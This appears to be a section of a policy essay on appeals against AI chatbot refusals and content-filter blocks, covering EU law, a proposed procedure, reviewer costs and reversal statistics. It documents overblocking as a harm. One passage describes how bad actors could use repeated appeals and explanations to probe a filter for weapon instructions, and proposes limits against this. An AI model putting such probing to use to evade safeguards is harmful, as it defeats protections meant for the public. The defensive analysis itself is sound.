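Schools have been slow to answer requests to unblock sites. In a 2012 survey by the American Association of School Librarians, about nine in ten respondents could make such a request, but only about a quarter got an answer within hours, and about a fifth waited a week or more. The district office usually made the decision, not the school. A teacher who plans ahead can wait two days, but a pupil who meets a block in the middle of a lesson will have moved on to another topic by then. The survey is old, and schools now use different filters, but the cause of the delay was organisational and could easily recur with AI.

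### Does EU law cover a chatbot's refusal?

The Digital Services Act probably doesn't give users the right to appeal a chatbot's refusal to write something, such as a massacre scene. Its rules on giving reasons and handling complaints concern material that users provide, such as a post, and after a refusal there is no post to restore.

In the most detailed analysis, *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) accept that the model's answers are not information provided by the user, but argue that the user's prompts are, and that ChatGPT stores them at the user's request. That would make ChatGPT a "hosting service", which must give its users reasons. According to the Act's contents list, published by the German media law institute EMR (2022), the complaint and settlement stages apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread material to the public.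 Prompts are private, so they don't meet that condition. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files, usually do, because their makers can publish them.

Even if OpenAI hosts the prompt, a refusal normally leaves it visible to the user in the conversation. A lawyer could argue that refusing an answer is a partial suspension of the service, which also requires reasons. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* slightly supports this argument, because OpenAI reports even warnings to users under the heading of suspension. But no court seems to have ruled on it.

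| What the company does | What the user can probably claim |
|---|---|
| **Removes a public custom GPT about a war novel** | Reasons, a complaint and outside settlement |
| **Suspends a novelist's account** | Reasons, and a complaint where the service counts as a platform |
| **Refuses to translate a chapter** | Nothing clear; reasons, if the argument about partial suspension succeeds |

The companies' reports leave open whether users can appeal a refused answer. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" but does not list refused answers among them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the Act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and that the model's training and prompt classifiers also protect users in the parts it doesn't cover.

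On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, yearly independent audits and access to data for regulators. It mentions no appeal for individual users.

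It is also unclear how far the designation reaches beyond search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience. They write that it "remains to be seen" whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but they think it may still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

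If so, the law could deal with overblocking as a pattern even though it doesn't cover single cases. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights, such as the freedom to receive information. A model that regularly refused to translate testimony about a genocide could plausibly harm that freedom. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data to study such risks, so someone outside the company might finally count the refusals. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 6% of global revenue.

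Smaller services have fewer obligations. Anthropic reported that it was well below the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users in the six months to October 2025. As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have said publicly that companies must offer an appeal when a chatbot refuses a request, so for now a company would have to offer one voluntarily.

### A procedure for AI

The procedure below combines the useful parts of these models. It takes stated reasons and a complaint process from Europe, published decisions from the Board, and from the library, a person nearby who can fix an obvious mistake. It uses the fastest parts first, so that most people never need the slower ones.

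The notice should specify which layer stopped the text, under which category, and whether the user can appeal. For depictions of violence, it should also identify the passage. Adaptiv got only an error code for "Raksha Bandhan". If the notice had identified the Hindi idiom that Adaptiv suspects triggered the block, a Hindi speaker could have explained it in a sentence.

The reason given for a block should come from the system's records. Chatbots are bad at explaining blocks by other software, and one user quoted by Gao and colleagues thought that ChatGPT would "just make up something based on the prompt". Refusals by the model itself are harder to explain because there may be no score to report. The model can name the rule it is applying, but the notice should make clear that this explanation comes only from the model.

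A user whose text is blocked should get an immediate second review and be able to add the surrounding pages, the title and date, or a line of explanation. A slower model should then apply the written policy to the passage in its context. This should be a different model from the classifier that blocked the text, which would probably repeat its mistake if given the same words. Marlena Wisniak, a human rights lawyer, told Hendrix that notices and appeals are among the most promising uses of language models in moderation. An error at this stage leaves the user no worse off, provided that a person can still review the case.

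A school or library account should let named teachers or librarians override the filter to release a particular text to particular readers. A teacher could open *Titus Andronicus* to one class without changing the setting for the whole school. The override should cover depictions of violence, but not usable attack instructions or sexual material involving minors. The system should record who used the override and for what, but teachers shouldn't have to justify their choice of text to the software company.

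Local staff can overblock too, as the Salford case showed, so the override should only loosen the filter. A head teacher who wants to withhold a book should have to use the library's reconsideration procedure instead.

If the filter blocks the same work for several users, or an archive reports trouble with a whole collection, a person who reads the language of the material should review it. For an archive with 50,000 newspaper pages, the reviewer could check a sample and clear the collection, so that the archivist doesn't have to appeal page by page.

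Users shouldn't have to work out whose mistake it was. Wisniak told Hendrix that it is hard to know whether to appeal to the platform or to the company behind the model, and that neither may know how the model reached its decision. The company that sells the product should accept the appeal and pass it to the model maker if the error came from the model. Model makers would need to give their business customers a way to forward these appeals. Adaptiv could then have gotten an answer by sending a single report.

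**Published precedents.** The company should publish short accounts of cases that changed or clarified a rule, leaving out private details. For example, it might explain why it cleared a lynching report that quotes the mob with approval. Developers can add these cases to a classifier's written policy and to the tests they run before each update. The precedents should include obscure works in many languages, or they will mostly protect books that were already safe. An outside panel could choose some of the cases, since a company has little reason to publicise its worst cases.

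Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, asked whether AI companies should report how often they reject prompts and why. In Europe, platforms already have to report how many complaints they received and whether they upheld or reversed their decisions (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*). AI companies could publish the same figures for blocked requests, broken down by layer, language and subject, along with the typical wait for a decision.

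### What carries over from the library

Much of the procedure for reconsidering challenged books suits an AI filter, but some of it requires a physical book and several weeks.

| Library safeguard | Use in an AI appeal |
|---|---|
| **Written criteria** | Carries over |
| **Judging the whole work** | Carries over, except for usable instructions |
| **Written reasons** | Carries over |
| **Committee that reads the book** | Only for disputes that affect many readers |
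| **Limit on repeat complaints** | Carries over in a new form: once a reviewer clears a text, the filter should not block it again |
| **Work stays available during the review** | Mostly doesn't carry over |

A library can keep a book on the shelf while it reviews a complaint, because the complaint comes before any removal. A filter blocks a request before the user can object. If the user asked for a new story, there is no story to keep available during the appeal, and a user who supplied a memoir for translation still has the memoir but not the translation.

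Some partial substitutes exist. If one page of a 300-page book fails, the program can process the other 299 and mark the gap. If an update blocks a collection that the previous version processed, the company can restore the old setting for that customer during the review, as long as the dispute is about depictions of violence, not instructions for it. A chatbot that won't reproduce a published story can at least tell the reader that a library has it.

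### How many reviewers?

The procedure is affordable only if software settles most appeals. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day and blocks 0.5% of them, or 50,000. Suppose also that users appeal 3% of the blocks. No company seems to publish this rate for blocked requests, but it is close to the rate for account bans in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), where 398,000 appeals followed 11.4 million bans, or 3.5%. That gives:

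50,000 × 0.03 = 1,500 appeals a day

If the automatic second look settles 80% of them, 300 go to a person. At ten minutes each, they take 50 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases and works five days out of seven covers part of this, so the service needs:

(50 / 6) × (7 / 5) ≈ 12 reviewers

The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Scenario | Appeals a day | Cases for a person | Reviewers |
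|---|---|---|---|
| **As above** | 1,500 | 300 | 12 |
| **No automatic second look** | 1,500 | 1,500 | 59 |
| **Appealing is so easy that 20% do it** | 10,000 | 2,000 | 78 |

These figures leave out holidays, managers and the need to cover many languages. The number of reviewers also grows in proportion to the number of requests, so a service with a billion requests a day would need about 1,200 reviewers in the first scenario. That is a real expense, but a modest one for a company of that size.

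Ten minutes is enough to read a passage and a few pages around it, but not a novel. If each of the 300 cases required six hours of reading, the service would need 420 reviewers instead of 12. The service should therefore limit full reading to works that the filter blocks repeatedly or that an institution needs.

### Cost, probing and delay

Even 12 reviewers would be too many for a small developer. European law exempts micro and small enterprises from the complaint rules for platforms for this reason. A small company could still give reasons, since its software has to record them anyway, and it could send disputes to the supplier of the model or filter. The supplier can spread the cost over all its customers, and one correction may fix the same mistake for hundreds of apps.

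Bad actors are a more serious problem, because an appeal could help them learn how the filter works. Someone who wants weapon instructions could submit one version after another and use each explanation to improve the next. Suppose that the second look wrongly clears 5% of harmful requests. If a user can try ten times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

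The service should allow one automatic review per text, treat close variants as the same text, and require new context for another attempt. It can also vary how much detail it gives in its reasons. It can safely tell a novelist that a paragraph counted as "extreme gore". When it blocks a request for instructions, such as how to make explosives, it can name only the category, because identifying the sentence that triggered the block might help people evade the filter. This will frustrate a few chemists with legitimate requests.

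Delay can make an appeal worthless even if the user wins. A pupil with an essay due tomorrow gains nothing from a decision in 90 days, and users blocked by an AI tool have often found another within minutes. The second look and the teacher's override are meant for these people. Human review is useful mainly for long projects, such as an archive, and for the next person who submits the same text. A company that offered only the slow stages would have an appeals process, but it would help almost nobody who used it.

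### Why reversal rates mislead

A reversal rate is the share of appeals in which the company changes its decision. It doesn't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample.

Suppose that a filter blocks 1,000 requests, of which 100 were harmless. If 20% of the people with harmless requests appeal and only 1% of the others do, there are 20 good appeals and 9 bad ones. With perfect reviewers, the reversal rate is:

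20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 69%

The filter was wrong only 10% of the time. Now suppose that the company hides the appeal button, so that only 2% of the people with harmless requests find it, while the others are as persistent as before. The reversal rate falls to:

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

The filter is as inaccurate as before and the service is worse, but the published reversal rate looks much better. Careless reviewers who reject good appeals would lower the rate too. European platforms' 30% reversal rate therefore doesn't mean that 30% of their decisions were wrong, and the outside bodies' 52% comes from a small group of users persistent enough to take a dispute that far.

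Figures for account bans, such as Anthropic's, are hard to interpret. Anthropic's figures for the earlier periods come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July–December 2024** | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| **January–June 2025** | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
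| **January–June 2026** | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed their appeals more generously, or heard from a different mix of users. The totals don't show which explanation is right. They include bans for reasons unrelated to content, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, and exclude blocked answers.

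Appeals also miss silent failures, such as a lost archive page or a softened translation, because nobody contests a gap they haven't noticed.

The remedy is to check blocks that nobody appealed. Each month, a company could draw 1,000 blocked requests at random and have people judge them with the full context. If 10% turned out to be harmless, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way:

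1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The review would need separate samples for fiction, history and less common languages, because a general sample might contain only a few examples of each. It would also need to protect privacy, since only users who appeal have agreed to let someone read their text. The company could ask users for permission in advance, remove names before the review, or test the filter on public-domain books and archives instead of private conversations.
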